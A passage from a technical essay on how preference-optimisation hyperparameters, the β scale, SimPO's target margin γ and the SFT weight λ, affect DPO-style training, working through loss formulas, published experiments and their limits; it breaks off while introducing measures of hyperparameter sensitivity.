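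For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate on low-gap data from 42% to 33%. On high-gap data, the same change raised the win rate from 7% to 31%, with 28% at a β of 0.3, according to Fan and colleagues' table of the β-DPO results. A developer who tuned β on one of these datasets and reused it on the other would have chosen the worst of the three values.

Wu and colleagues explain the pattern by how informative the pairs are. A model can learn fine distinctions from close pairs, so a low β that permits large updates is useful, while training on pairs that are easy to tell apart risks overfitting. The formula for the ideal gap is consistent with this explanation. If judges agree 60% of the time on low-gap pairs and 99% on high-gap pairs, the ideal unscaled gaps are about 4 and 46 at a β of 0.1, and about 0.8 and 9 at a β of 0.5. The high-gap data therefore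 requires more movement at a β of 0.5 than the low-gap data does at 0.1. Fan and colleagues prefer an explanation based on how β weights the pairs. In their account, close pairs contribute evenly when β is small, while a large β concentrates training on wrongly ordered pairs and drops those that are already far apart.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, partly because the two datasets differ in more than the size of the gap. The rejected responses in the high-gap data come from a model that is probably much like the policy at the start of training, so making them less probable also makes the policy's own typical answers less probable. A win rate of 7% looks more like the result of a damaged model than a slightly overfitted one. Other ways of producing high-gap pairs might give a milder result.

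Real datasets usually contain pairs of both kinds. When Wu and colleagues mixed their two datasets in equal parts, the win rate no longer followed a simple trend in β. They took this as a reason to let β change from batch to batch during training.

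## What the target margin γ does

In SimPO, the weight of a preference pair falls as the policy widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The weight is $\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their length-normalised log-probabilities. β sets how steeply the weight falls as $\Delta$ grows, and the target margin γ is the value of the scaled gap $\beta\Delta$ at which the weight is 1/2.

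Meng and colleagues introduce γ by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - \gamma\big)$$

With a target margin, the chosen response needs a reward lead of γ to have an even chance of winning. Statisticians call such a term a home advantage, because in sport the home team tends to beat an equally good visitor. Here the rejected response has the advantage. If γ is 1 and the rewards are equal, the formula gives the chosen response a 27% chance, so the loss on that pair is 1.31 instead of the 0.69 it would be without a margin.

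### Logistic, hinge and squared losses

A target margin works differently in each type of loss. SimPO's logistic loss keeps pushing after the unscaled gap reaches γ/β. The gradient weight is still 1/2 at that point and fades gradually as the gap widens. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which studies how preference training makes models more confident in false statements, incorrectly describes the loss as pushing only until the gap reaches γ/β. The push would also fade gradually with γ at zero, so γ only affects how far the policy moves before the push fades.

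The hinge loss in SLiC-HF does have a threshold. Zhao and colleagues write it as

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

and a pair stops contributing to this term once its gap reaches δ. They set δ to 1.0. Because the loss compares whole responses, the push ends when the chosen response is 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. For two 50-token summaries, that is a difference of 0.02 per token. SimPO with β at 2 and γ at 1 asks for 0.5 per token.

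IPO's loss is the squared difference between the unscaled gap in log-ratios and $1/(2\beta)$. The 1/2 is a difference between two average win rates. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, IPO's ideal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{w/\beta}$, where $w$ is the response's average win rate against a fixed set of competitors. Suppose the competitors are two responses, each drawn half of the time, and judges always prefer the first. The first wins every comparison with the second and, by convention, half of those with itself, so its average win rate is 3/4. The second's is 1/4. Dividing the difference of 1/2 by $\beta$ gives the ideal gap in log-ratios, $1/(2\beta)$.

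If judges prefer the first response only 80% of the time, the averages are 0.65 and 0.35, so the ideal gap is $0.3/\beta$. Minimising the squared loss on the labels alone gives this value, because the 20% of labels that are reversed pull the gap in the other direction. With β at 0.1, the ideal gap is 3 for IPO and 13.9 for DPO.

This averaging needs several labels per pair or per group of similar pairs. An isolated pair with one label keeps the full target of $1/(2\beta)$. *Margin Adaptive DPO* points out that a uniform target strengthens the training signal for pairs with a small true difference in reward and weakens it for pairs with a large one.

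The table shows how strongly each loss pushes a pair's scaled gap to widen. All three columns use a target of 1 so that they can be compared, although IPO's own target is 1/2. A negative number means the loss narrows the gap.

| Scaled gap | Logistic (SimPO) | Hinge (SLiC-HF) | Squared (IPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0 | −2 |
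| 4 | 0.05 | 0 | −6 |

### Why SimPO has a margin

Meng and colleagues take the target margin from classification, where training a model to separate two classes by a wider margin usually improves its performance on new examples. In preference optimisation, the two classes are the chosen and rejected responses to the same prompt.

For the Mistral model that had gone through SFT only, setting γ to zero reduced the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5% to 16.8% and the Arena-Hard score from 16.6% to 11.7%. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the win rate fell from 32.1% to 30.9% and the Arena-Hard score from 21.0% to 20.5%. γ had been 1.6 for the first model and 0.3 for the second, so the larger loss came from removing the larger margin. The second model's losses are too small to count as evidence, since the standard deviation of its AlpacaEval 2 win rate is about 1.4 points.

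Even the first result may overstate the value of a margin, because Meng and colleagues chose β and the learning rate for SimPO with a margin and don't mention retuning them for the runs without one. Removing length normalisation lowered the win rate more than removing the margin did in both cases, to 11.9% and 19.1%.

Meng and colleagues also trained the SFT-only Mistral model with a range of γ values. As γ rose, the policy ranked more held-out pairs correctly, as classifier theory would predict, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. A larger γ also spread out the reward gaps and lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses. As in DPO, the gap between the chosen and rejected responses can widen while both lose probability. They suspect a trade-off between fitting the rewards and keeping sensible probabilities for text, and leave the question to later work.

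### The reference model as a margin for each pair

DPO has no γ, but its reference model does a similar job. Let $z_\theta$ be the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's under the policy, and $z_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference model. The scaled gap in the DPO loss is then

$$\beta\,\rho(y_w) - \beta\,\rho(y_l) \;=\; \beta z_\theta \;-\; \underbrace{\beta z_{\text{ref}}}_{\gamma_{\text{ref}}}$$

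The first term on the right depends only on the policy. The second is in the same position as γ in SimPO and stays constant during training, but its value differs from pair to pair. SimPO drops this term, divides the log-probabilities by length, and subtracts the same constant, γ, from every pair's gap.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −120. With β at 0.1, $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ is 2. The policy starts out favouring the chosen response by 20, and this gap has to grow before the loss falls below its starting value. If the two log-probabilities are swapped, $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ is −2. The loss then falls as soon as the policy's preference for the rejected response shrinks from 20 to 19, even though that response is still far more probable.

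Meng and colleagues found no benefit from adding a constant γ to DPO. The length-controlled win rate went from 15.1% to 15.2% for the SFT-only Mistral model and from 26.8% to 23.0% for the instruction-tuned one. They think DPO's built-in margin is the likely reason. That might explain the SFT-only result, but it doesn't obviously explain the instruction-tuned model's loss of 3.8 points.

SimPO's γ is not an average of DPO's margins either. Fan and colleagues measured the initial gap between the length-normalised log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses on four preference datasets, using each dataset's own starting model. The median gap was zero in all four, so the starting model favoured the rejected response about half of the time. A constant equal to the typical reference margin would therefore be close to zero, but SimPO works best with a clearly positive γ. Wu, Wang and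 colleagues (2025), whose *AlphaDPO* method gives each pair its own margin, interpret γ as the constant gap of a uniform reference model, but that gap is also zero after length normalisation.

A negative reference margin makes it hard for DPO to reverse the reference model's ranking. Let $c$ be the rejected response's log-probability under the reference model minus the chosen one's. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove that the policy ranks the chosen response at least as high as the rejected one exactly when

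$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

With β at 0.1, the loss on that pair must fall from 0.69 to 0.13 if $c$ is 20, and to 0.007 if $c$ is 50. When its validation loss was at its lowest, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

That isn't necessarily a failure. Chosen responses are often longer, which lowers their total log-probability, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. The result does mean that DPO trains the policy to favour the chosen response more than the reference model did, while SimPO with a positive γ trains it to favour the chosen response outright.

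### A separate coefficient for the reference model

In the DPO loss, β multiplies both the policy's log-probabilities and the reference model's. The computer scientist Kyunghyun Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, gives the two terms separate coefficients. Cho calls the second one γ, but it is a different number from SimPO's margin, so κ stands for it here:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta z_\theta - \kappa z_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

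DPO is the case where κ equals β. Setting them equal assumes that the reference model's confidence is on the right scale. Suppose a developer squares the reference model's probability for every response and rescales the results to sum to one. The new model ranks responses as before, but its log-probability gaps are twice as large, which doubles every pair's margin in DPO. With a separate coefficient, the developer can halve κ and recover the original loss.

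Cho thinks that the two reference models should lead to roughly the same policy, since only the ranking matters. But DPO's derivation penalises divergence from the reference model's actual probabilities, so a more confident reference model imposes a different constraint. Dividing the expression inside the brackets by β shows that Cho's loss is DPO with $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\kappa/\beta}$, rescaled, as its reference model. κ therefore sets how much weight to give the reference model's confidence, and at κ = 0 the reference model has no influence.

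A hinge version shows what the reference term asks for. That loss is zero once

$$z_\theta \;\ge\; \frac{\kappa}{\beta}\, z_{\text{ref}}$$

If κ equals β and training starts from the reference model, every pair meets this condition at the first step and the policy doesn't change. If κ is much larger, Cho finds that the policy learns mainly from pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly, because those have positive margins to reach. If κ is zero, the policy learns from the pairs it ranks wrongly. Ordinary DPO uses a logistic loss, which starts at 0.69 and gives every pair a weight of 1/2. Cho suggests that DPO also starts with a loss near zero and so learns very little, but that applies to the hinge loss, not the logistic loss.

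Chen, Cho and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia 2.8B with nine values of κ/β from 0 to 2. Better ranking accuracy went with a higher win rate among models whose weights stayed close to the starting point, but with a lower win rate among those that had moved further. Meng and colleagues saw a similar divergence when they raised γ too far.

### How β changes the margin

In the usual form of SimPO, γ stands outside the factor β. The scaled gap reaches its target when $\beta\Delta = \gamma$, so the gap that the policy needs in actual log-probability is

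$$\Delta = \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

With γ at 1 and β at 2, the chosen response's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected response's by 0.5, which makes its typical token $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as probable. If β rises to 10 and γ stays at 1, the required difference falls to 0.1 per token, a factor of only 1.11. For two responses of 200 tokens, the target for the total log-probability gap falls from 100 to 20. To keep it at 100, γ has to rise to 5.

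The next table gives the weight of a pair under these three settings.

| Gap per token, Δ | β = 2, γ = 1 | β = 10, γ = 1 | β = 10, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.12 |

Raising β alone moves the halfway point from 0.5 to 0.1, so a pair with a gap of 0.3 goes from more than half weight to almost none. Raising γ in proportion returns the halfway point to 0.5 but doesn't restore the original weights, because the curve is now steeper. Some developers therefore search over the ratio γ/β, so that they can adjust the curve's position separately from its steepness.

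DPO avoids this problem because its margin $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ contains β as a factor, so the policy has to exceed the same reference gap for every β. In IPO, the target for the unscaled gap does shrink as β rises, but this is by design.

It is easy to change β without adjusting γ in PyTorch's *SimPOLoss*, which takes them as separate arguments with defaults of 2.0 and 0.5. A developer who raises β to 10 and leaves γ at 0.5 cuts the required gap, γ/β, from 0.25 to 0.05 per token.

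Published values of γ can also mislead when read without β. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, Meng and colleagues first used a β of 2.5 and a γ of 1.4. After relabelling the data with a stronger reward model, they used a β of 10 and a γ of 3. γ more than doubled, but the required gap per token, γ/β, fell from 0.56 to 0.30. Their recommended range for γ, 0.5 to 1.5, is paired with a β between 2.0 and 2.5. At a β of 10, that range would require a gap of only 0.05 to 0.15 per token, less than in most of their own runs.

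### Low-gap and high-gap data

Fan and colleagues tested whether the best γ depends on the quality gap within the pairs. They trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO on low-gap and high-gap data at three values of γ, and GPT-4 judged the results. Following the earlier experiments on β, they used a small β for the low-gap data and a large one for the high-gap data.

| | γ = 6 | γ = 3 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
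| Low-gap data (β = 2), win rate | 3.2% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
| Required gap per token | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| High-gap data (β = 10), win rate | 31.5% | 30.7% | 30.2% |
| Required gap per token | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate by 46 points on low-gap data and lowered it by about 1 point on high-gap data. Fan and colleagues conclude that performance is much more sensitive to γ on low-gap data, and that γ should match the gaps in a dataset.

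The experiment doesn't establish either claim, because β differed between the two datasets. At a β of 2, a γ of 6 requires a log-probability gap of 3 per token, so the chosen response's typical token must be about 20 times as probable as the rejected response's. Even if the policy gave every token in the chosen response a probability of 1, it would have to push the probability of the rejected response's typical token below 5%. Training towards such a target might ruin a model on any data. The largest gap required in the high-gap runs was only 0.6.

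The two sets of runs barely overlap in the gap they required of the policy. The closest settings, a γ of 1 on low-gap data and a γ of 6 on high-gap data, each gave the best result for their dataset. Sensitivity to γ might therefore be the same on both kinds of data when the required gap is equal. The 1.3-point change on high-gap data is also too small to show that such data favours a large γ, especially as Fan and colleagues report no repeated runs for this experiment.

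The comparison within the low-gap data is sounder, because β stayed at 2. The model failed with a γ of 6 but worked with a γ of 3, and cutting γ from 3 to 1 added 2.5 points. This suggests that performance is tolerable over a wide range of γ and drops steeply somewhere above that range. However, only one of the three values is in the range that developers normally use with a β of 2.

Fan and colleagues support their conclusion by arguing that close pairs share many words, which need no separation, so the total margin should be small. They add that γ corresponds to the reference model's gap, which they expect to be smaller in low-gap data. Their measurements for Llama 3 don't support this. They class the dataset labelled by the stronger reward model as low-gap and the other as high-gap, but the starting model's gaps are slightly wider on the low-gap dataset. The 95th percentile is 0.35 there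 and 0.33 on the high-gap dataset, where each gap is a fraction of the two log-probabilities' combined size. It seems that two responses can be close in quality without being close in probability.

A fairer test would train on both datasets at the same values of β and the same required gaps. If γ still had a larger effect when training on the low-gap data, the difference would have to come from the data.

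## What the SFT weight λ does

β and γ act only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so training can lower the loss while making the chosen response less probable, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster. Developers add an SFT term, with weight λ, to counter this.

### How the chosen response loses probability

Suppose the reference model gives two 200-token responses the same log-probability, −100, and β is 0.1.

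| | Chosen | Rejected | Unscaled gap | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0.69 |
| After training | −120 | −160 | 40 | 0.02 |

The loss is now almost zero, but the chosen response has become 485 million times less probable. This drop is less serious than it sounds, because the response's typical token has lost only about 10% of its probability. It matters more which other responses gain the probability that the chosen and rejected responses have lost.

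In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall likelihood displacement. They class it as benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and as catastrophic if those responses are much worse. To study it in a simple setting, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time, using prompts that contain a statement and ask the model to agree or disagree in a single token. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as "yes" gained, which is harmless. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained.

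Razin and colleagues explain this effect using the vectors that a model uses to score each possible next token. DPO moves the model's internal state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction removes the large part that the two vectors share, and the remainder may point towards an unrelated token, or one with the opposite meaning. They saw the same effect with one prompt, one-token responses and no SFT, although other researchers had blamed limited model capacity, long responses or the earlier SFT stage. It also happened with IPO.

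They then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs that favoured refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing the pairs whose two responses the model represented most similarly prevented this, and worked better than adding an SFT term.

Preference datasets often pair similar responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compares models before and after DPO on test data and finds that both the chosen and the rejected response become much less probable, which it links partly to how developers generate these datasets. This drop isn't always harmful, since in *AIPO* (2024) a variant of DPO kept improving over several rounds of training while both log-probabilities fell. *AIPO*'s final method still includes an SFT term as a precaution against rapid changes in the model's output.

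### What the SFT term adds to each update

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, and let $q = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ be the strength with which the preference term acts on each of them. A small step of plain gradient descent on one pair changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

$$(q + \lambda)\,\|g_w\|^2 \;-\; q\; g_w \cdot g_l$$

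The first part raises the chosen response. The second is a side effect of lowering the rejected one, since both responses depend on the same network weights. Write $k$ for $g_w \cdot g_l / \|g_w\|^2$, which measures how strongly the two are coupled. The chosen response keeps its probability only if

$$\lambda \;\ge\; (k - 1)\,q$$

Without an SFT term, it falls whenever $k$ is above 1. This can happen when the responses are similar and the rejected one has the larger gradient, as improbable responses tend to. (The similarity score that Razin and colleagues use to filter pairs has the same structure, with the model's internal representations in place of gradients.)

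At the start of training with β = 0.1, $q$ is 0.05, so λ must be at least 0.005 if $k$ is 1.1 and at least 0.025 if $k$ is 1.5.

These values look tiny because λ here multiplies the log-probability of the whole response. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, divide the SFT term by the response's length:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\,\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

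So λ equals $\alpha/|y_w|$, and for a response of 200 tokens, an α of 1 gives a λ of 0.005. Copying a weight of 1 into code that doesn't divide by length would make the SFT term 200 times stronger for that response.

The balance between the two terms also shifts during training, because the preference term weakens as the gap widens while λ stays constant. With an α of 1, a β of 0.1 and 200 tokens, the SFT term starts at a tenth of the preference term's strength. The two are equal once the scaled gap reaches about 2.9, and by a scaled gap of 5 the SFT term is about seven times stronger, so the later part of training is mostly imitation.

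An SFT term doesn't prevent the change in the example, because with an α of 1 the total loss still drops from 1.19 to 0.62. If the policy had reached the same gap by leaving the chosen response at −100 and moving the rejected one to −140, the total would be 0.52. The DPO loss is the same in both cases, but the SFT term makes the total lower in the second.

### SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO

The three methods in the earlier table that include an SFT term use it differently. In SLiC-HF, the term is meant to keep the policy near the SFT model without a second copy of that model in memory. The policy can be trained to imitate text other than the chosen response. Zhao and colleagues tried the original SFT summaries and the best of eight summaries sampled from the model. When a ranking model had selected the pairs, the win rates against human-written references were 86.2% and 85.5% respectively, so the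 choice of text made little difference.

*Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (2022), which describes the original version of the method, fixes the product of the regularisation weight λ and the learning rate at 10⁻⁵, so only one of the two has to be tuned. In the final runs, λ weighted a KL penalty instead of an SFT term.

CPO, introduced for machine translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), adds the SFT loss at full weight. Adding the same term to DPO improved translation into and out of English and brought DPO within one point of CPO on every quality metric. CPO needs half as much memory as DPO because it has no reference model.

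*ORPO* (2024) merges SFT and preference training into one stage that can start from a model with no fine-tuning. The model learns to answer mainly from the SFT loss, and λ sets the weight of the preference term added to it.

### The SFT loss as an adversarial regulariser

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give a theoretical justification for the SFT term. They start from a cautious objective, rather than from falling probabilities, and show that it turns into DPO plus an SFT loss.

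1. Judges follow the Bradley-Terry model with some true reward. That reward is bounded and belongs to the set of reward functions under consideration.

2. A finite dataset doesn't determine the true reward. Many functions fit the judgements about equally well but disagree about responses that the data doesn't cover. A policy that maximises only the best-fitting function may favour a response whose high reward is an accident.

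3. A developer should therefore choose the policy that does best under an unfavourable but plausible reward function:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r)\Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the data. The inner minimum picks a reward function under which the policy scores poorly, but a function that contradicts the judgements incurs a large loss. A small η keeps the chosen function close to the best fit. The objective subtracts the reward of a baseline policy because comparisons only reveal differences in reward.

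4. The maximum and minimum can change places. This requires the set of reward functions to be compact and the objective to satisfy a form of convexity over that set.

5. For each reward function, the best policy is then the $\pi_r$ from the derivation of DPO. Substituting the formula that expresses reward through $\pi_r$ turns the Bradley-Terry loss into the DPO loss, and the terms multiplied by η into

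$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[-r(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)\big] = \eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[-\log\pi_r(y \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

6. The dataset has to cover the baseline policy. Its chosen responses meet this condition, and using them as the baseline gives ordinary SFT on the chosen responses, with λ equal to ηβ.

Under these conditions, Liu and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall against any policy the data covers well shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. The proof sets both η and β in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so λ should shrink in proportion to $1/n$, falling to a quarter of its value when the amount of data quadruples.

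The fourth step is the hardest to defend for language models. It holds for convex sets of reward functions, such as linear ones, but the functions that a neural network can represent may not form a convex set. The guarantee also includes a factor of $(1 + e^R)^2$ for rewards between 0 and $R$, which exceeds 22,000 when $R$ is 5. And it compares the trained model only with policies that the data covers, so it is weak when the model already writes better than the people or models that wrote the chosen responses.

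Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contains only one comparison, in which the best response is preferred to the middle one. DPO can reach its minimum with half of the probability on the worst response, which is not in the data, as long as the middle one has none. Adding the SFT loss moves all the probability to the best response. The example favours the SFT loss because the chosen response is also the best of the three. If the unseen response had been better, the SFT loss would still have suppressed it.

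The gains in their chat experiments were small. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters with the term added and all other settings the same as for DPO. GPT-4 preferred the new models to the DPO ones in 56% and 54% of comparisons on 150 test prompts each, with a standard error of about 4 points. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other. The term did keep the probability of the chosen responses notably higher, even where quality barely changed.

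### Published values, and what goes wrong at the extremes

Pang and colleagues tried α at 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 in their first round of training and used 1 from then on. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used a weight of 0.2 to preserve the desired formatting and to stop the chosen responses' log-probabilities from falling. Meta also removed formatting tokens from the DPO loss, since tokens that occur in both responses receive contradictory training signals. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that evaluates other models' answers. Its developers tried 0.5 and 1 and chose 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also shows a weight of 1.0 in its example for the TRL library, but as an illustration rather than the result of a search.

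| Source | Training data | SFT weight | Multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | maths and science reasoning | 1 | log-probability per token |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | general post-training | 0.2 | probably log-probability per token |
| *Atla Selene Mini* | critiques and judgements | 1 | log-probability per token |
| Liu and colleagues | chat | 0.005 × β | log-probability of the whole response |
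| Liu and colleagues, later variant | chat, tested on maths and code | 0.2 | log-probability per token |

Liu and colleagues' chat setting is far weaker than the others. Their λ includes β as a factor, so the SFT term starts at 1% of the preference term's strength whatever β is, compared with about 10% for Pang and colleagues on a 200-token response. This may be one reason the chat results changed so little. With the per-token weight of 0.2, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, was 49.9%, compared with 45.3% for plain DPO and 45.4% before either kind of training.

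If λ is too small, the SFT term doesn't offset the side effect of lowering the rejected response, and the chosen response still loses probability. The minimum weight depends on the pairs. In the calculation above, an α of 1 is just enough when $k$ is 1.1, but a $k$ of 1.5 would need an α of 5. A larger β also raises the minimum early in training, because it strengthens the preference term.

If λ is too large, training turns into plain SFT. When Pang and colleagues trained on the chosen solutions alone, the rejected solutions also gained probability and remained nearly as likely as the chosen ones, presumably because correct and incorrect solutions share much of their text. With both the SFT and preference terms in the loss, the chosen solutions gained probability while the rejected ones lost it.

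### When the preference term already contains SFT

Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that in some methods the extra SFT term is redundant. They consider ORPO and ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning), a similar method that scores each response separately. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the typical per-token probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The preference terms can then be rewritten as

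$$\text{ASFT:}\quad -\log\pi_w - \log(1-\pi_l)$$

$$\text{ORPO:}\quad -\log\pi_w - \log(1-\pi_l) + \log\big[\pi_w(1-\pi_l) + \pi_l(1-\pi_w)\big]$$

The ORPO and ASFT preference losses both contain $-\log\pi_w$, which is the SFT loss. If λ multiplies the preference loss, as in ORPO, adding a separate SFT term to ASFT only raises the weight on $-\log\pi_w$ from λ to 1 + λ.

The case is weaker for ORPO, because its last term can cancel the SFT part. Suppose $\pi_w$ falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and $\pi_l$ from 0.4 to 0.1. ASFT's preference term rises from 1.20 to 1.71, so it penalises the change. ORPO's preference term falls from 0.51 to 0.37, because it depends only on the ratio of the two odds. It therefore allows the chosen response to lose probability, much as DPO does.

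The experiment is more persuasive than the algebra. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with and without the SFT term on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated chat responses, and tuned the learning rate for each variant. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with standard deviations of about 0.7 points.

| Starting model | Extra SFT term | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|
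| After SFT | no | 24.1% | 16.4% |
| After SFT | yes | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| Before SFT | yes | 14.8% | 14.5% |

DPO scored 23.4% when trained from the same SFT model, which scored 6.7%. When training started from that model, the extra term lowered ORPO's score by 10.7 points and ASFT's by 5. On Arena-Hard, it lowered ORPO's score from 15.3% to 7.7% and ASFT's from 10.6% to 7.5%.

These results show that a heavy SFT term does damage on this data, but not whether a light one would. For the runs that started before SFT, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried λ at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Since ORPO's λ multiplies the preference term, these amount to SFT weights of 10, 5, 2 and 1. The best result came at 1, the lightest SFT weight they tried, which is still heavy by Pang and colleagues' standard. At that weight, ORPO's SFT and preference terms act on the chosen response with equal strength when its typical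 token has a probability of 0.5 and the gap is zero. An SFT term that began at a tenth of the preference term's strength might have done much less damage, or none.

### Whether a separate SFT stage removes the need for λ

For chat data, a separate SFT stage seems to be enough. Gorbatovski and colleagues dropped the SFT term from all their later experiments, in which they also tuned β. The separate stage can be short. After SFT on 5–10% of a dataset of about 208,000 conversations, the preference methods reached at least 95% of the score they got after SFT on the full dataset. A separate stage has its own learning rate and number of epochs, but a developer can tune it once and reuse the model for every preference run, whereas each new value of λ requires another preference run.

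Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, also used SFT followed by plain DPO. Their best settings for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 176 Elo points over the SFT model, equivalent to winning 73% of comparisons. Their worst settings made the model worse than the SFT model. They didn't test λ, so it is unknown whether an SFT term would have prevented this drop.

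The evidence from reasoning data is different. Pang and colleagues sampled 20 or 30 solutions per problem, depending on the dataset, from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. The table shows test accuracy on GSM8K, the ARC-Challenge science questions and the harder MATH set after one round of training.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
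|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with SFT term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

On GSM8K, a separate SFT stage was no substitute for the SFT term. The stage didn't help DPO, and the chosen solutions lost probability faster than they did without the stage. When Pang and colleagues kept the SFT term, accuracy was 73.1% with or without the separate stage. On MATH, SFT alone gives nearly all of the improvement. The 1.3-point lead on ARC-Challenge is about the size of the sampling error.

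*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that DPO can teach a model to tell correct reasoning from incorrect without teaching it to produce correct reasoning. A simpler explanation that fits both sets of results is that an SFT term helps when imitating the chosen responses is good training in its own right. On GSM8K, SFT on the chosen solutions beat DPO, 65.2% to 61.8%. On UltraFeedback, the SFT model had a win rate of only 6.7%, which DPO raised to 23.4%, so a strong SFT term would pull the model back towards much weaker performance. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the experiments also differ in model, loss and SFT weight.

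Pang and colleagues' chosen and rejected solutions mostly came from the model they were training, so both were already fairly probable. They say it is unclear whether the SFT term is necessary for responses from other models, or how their approach would work on tasks with no clear best answer. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the same loss outside mathematics and science, to make a model less sycophantic, and reports better results than with plain DPO.

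The SFT term helps least when the chosen responses are worse than what the model already writes. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, had this problem with translations at Amazon. Their chosen responses were human corrections of an older system's output, and their 120-billion-parameter model was already better on most measures. Their method lowers the probability of both responses and penalises the policy only if its own original translation becomes less probable. (They call the weight on that penalty λ, but it is not an SFT weight.) For English to Hindi, the method raised the share of segments that passed all seven quality checks by 14.9 points. SFT on the corrections raised it by only 1.8 points and made terminology worse, while DPO made no measurable difference. They describe imitation as directly harmful in this setting, but their figures suggest that it mostly wastes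 the data. They didn't test DPO with an SFT term.

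## How sensitivity is measured and how large it is

Researchers measure sensitivity to loss settings in at least four ways, and a method can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Four measures

Most papers that propose a new loss report the best score from a hyperparameter grid search. That score shows what the loss can achieve after a search of the same size, but not how many of the other settings would have worked.

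The spread of scores over the grid shows how much a bad choice of hyperparameters can lower the score. It can be a standard deviation, the difference between the best and worst scores, or the score at some percentile. It depends on where the grid ends, because adding an unreasonable value of β widens the spread without changing the loss function.

The expected best of $k$ random trials describes a developer who can afford only $k$ runs, picks the settings at random and keeps the best model. For a grid of $n$ scores, sorted from the lowest $x_1$ to the highest $x_n$, it is

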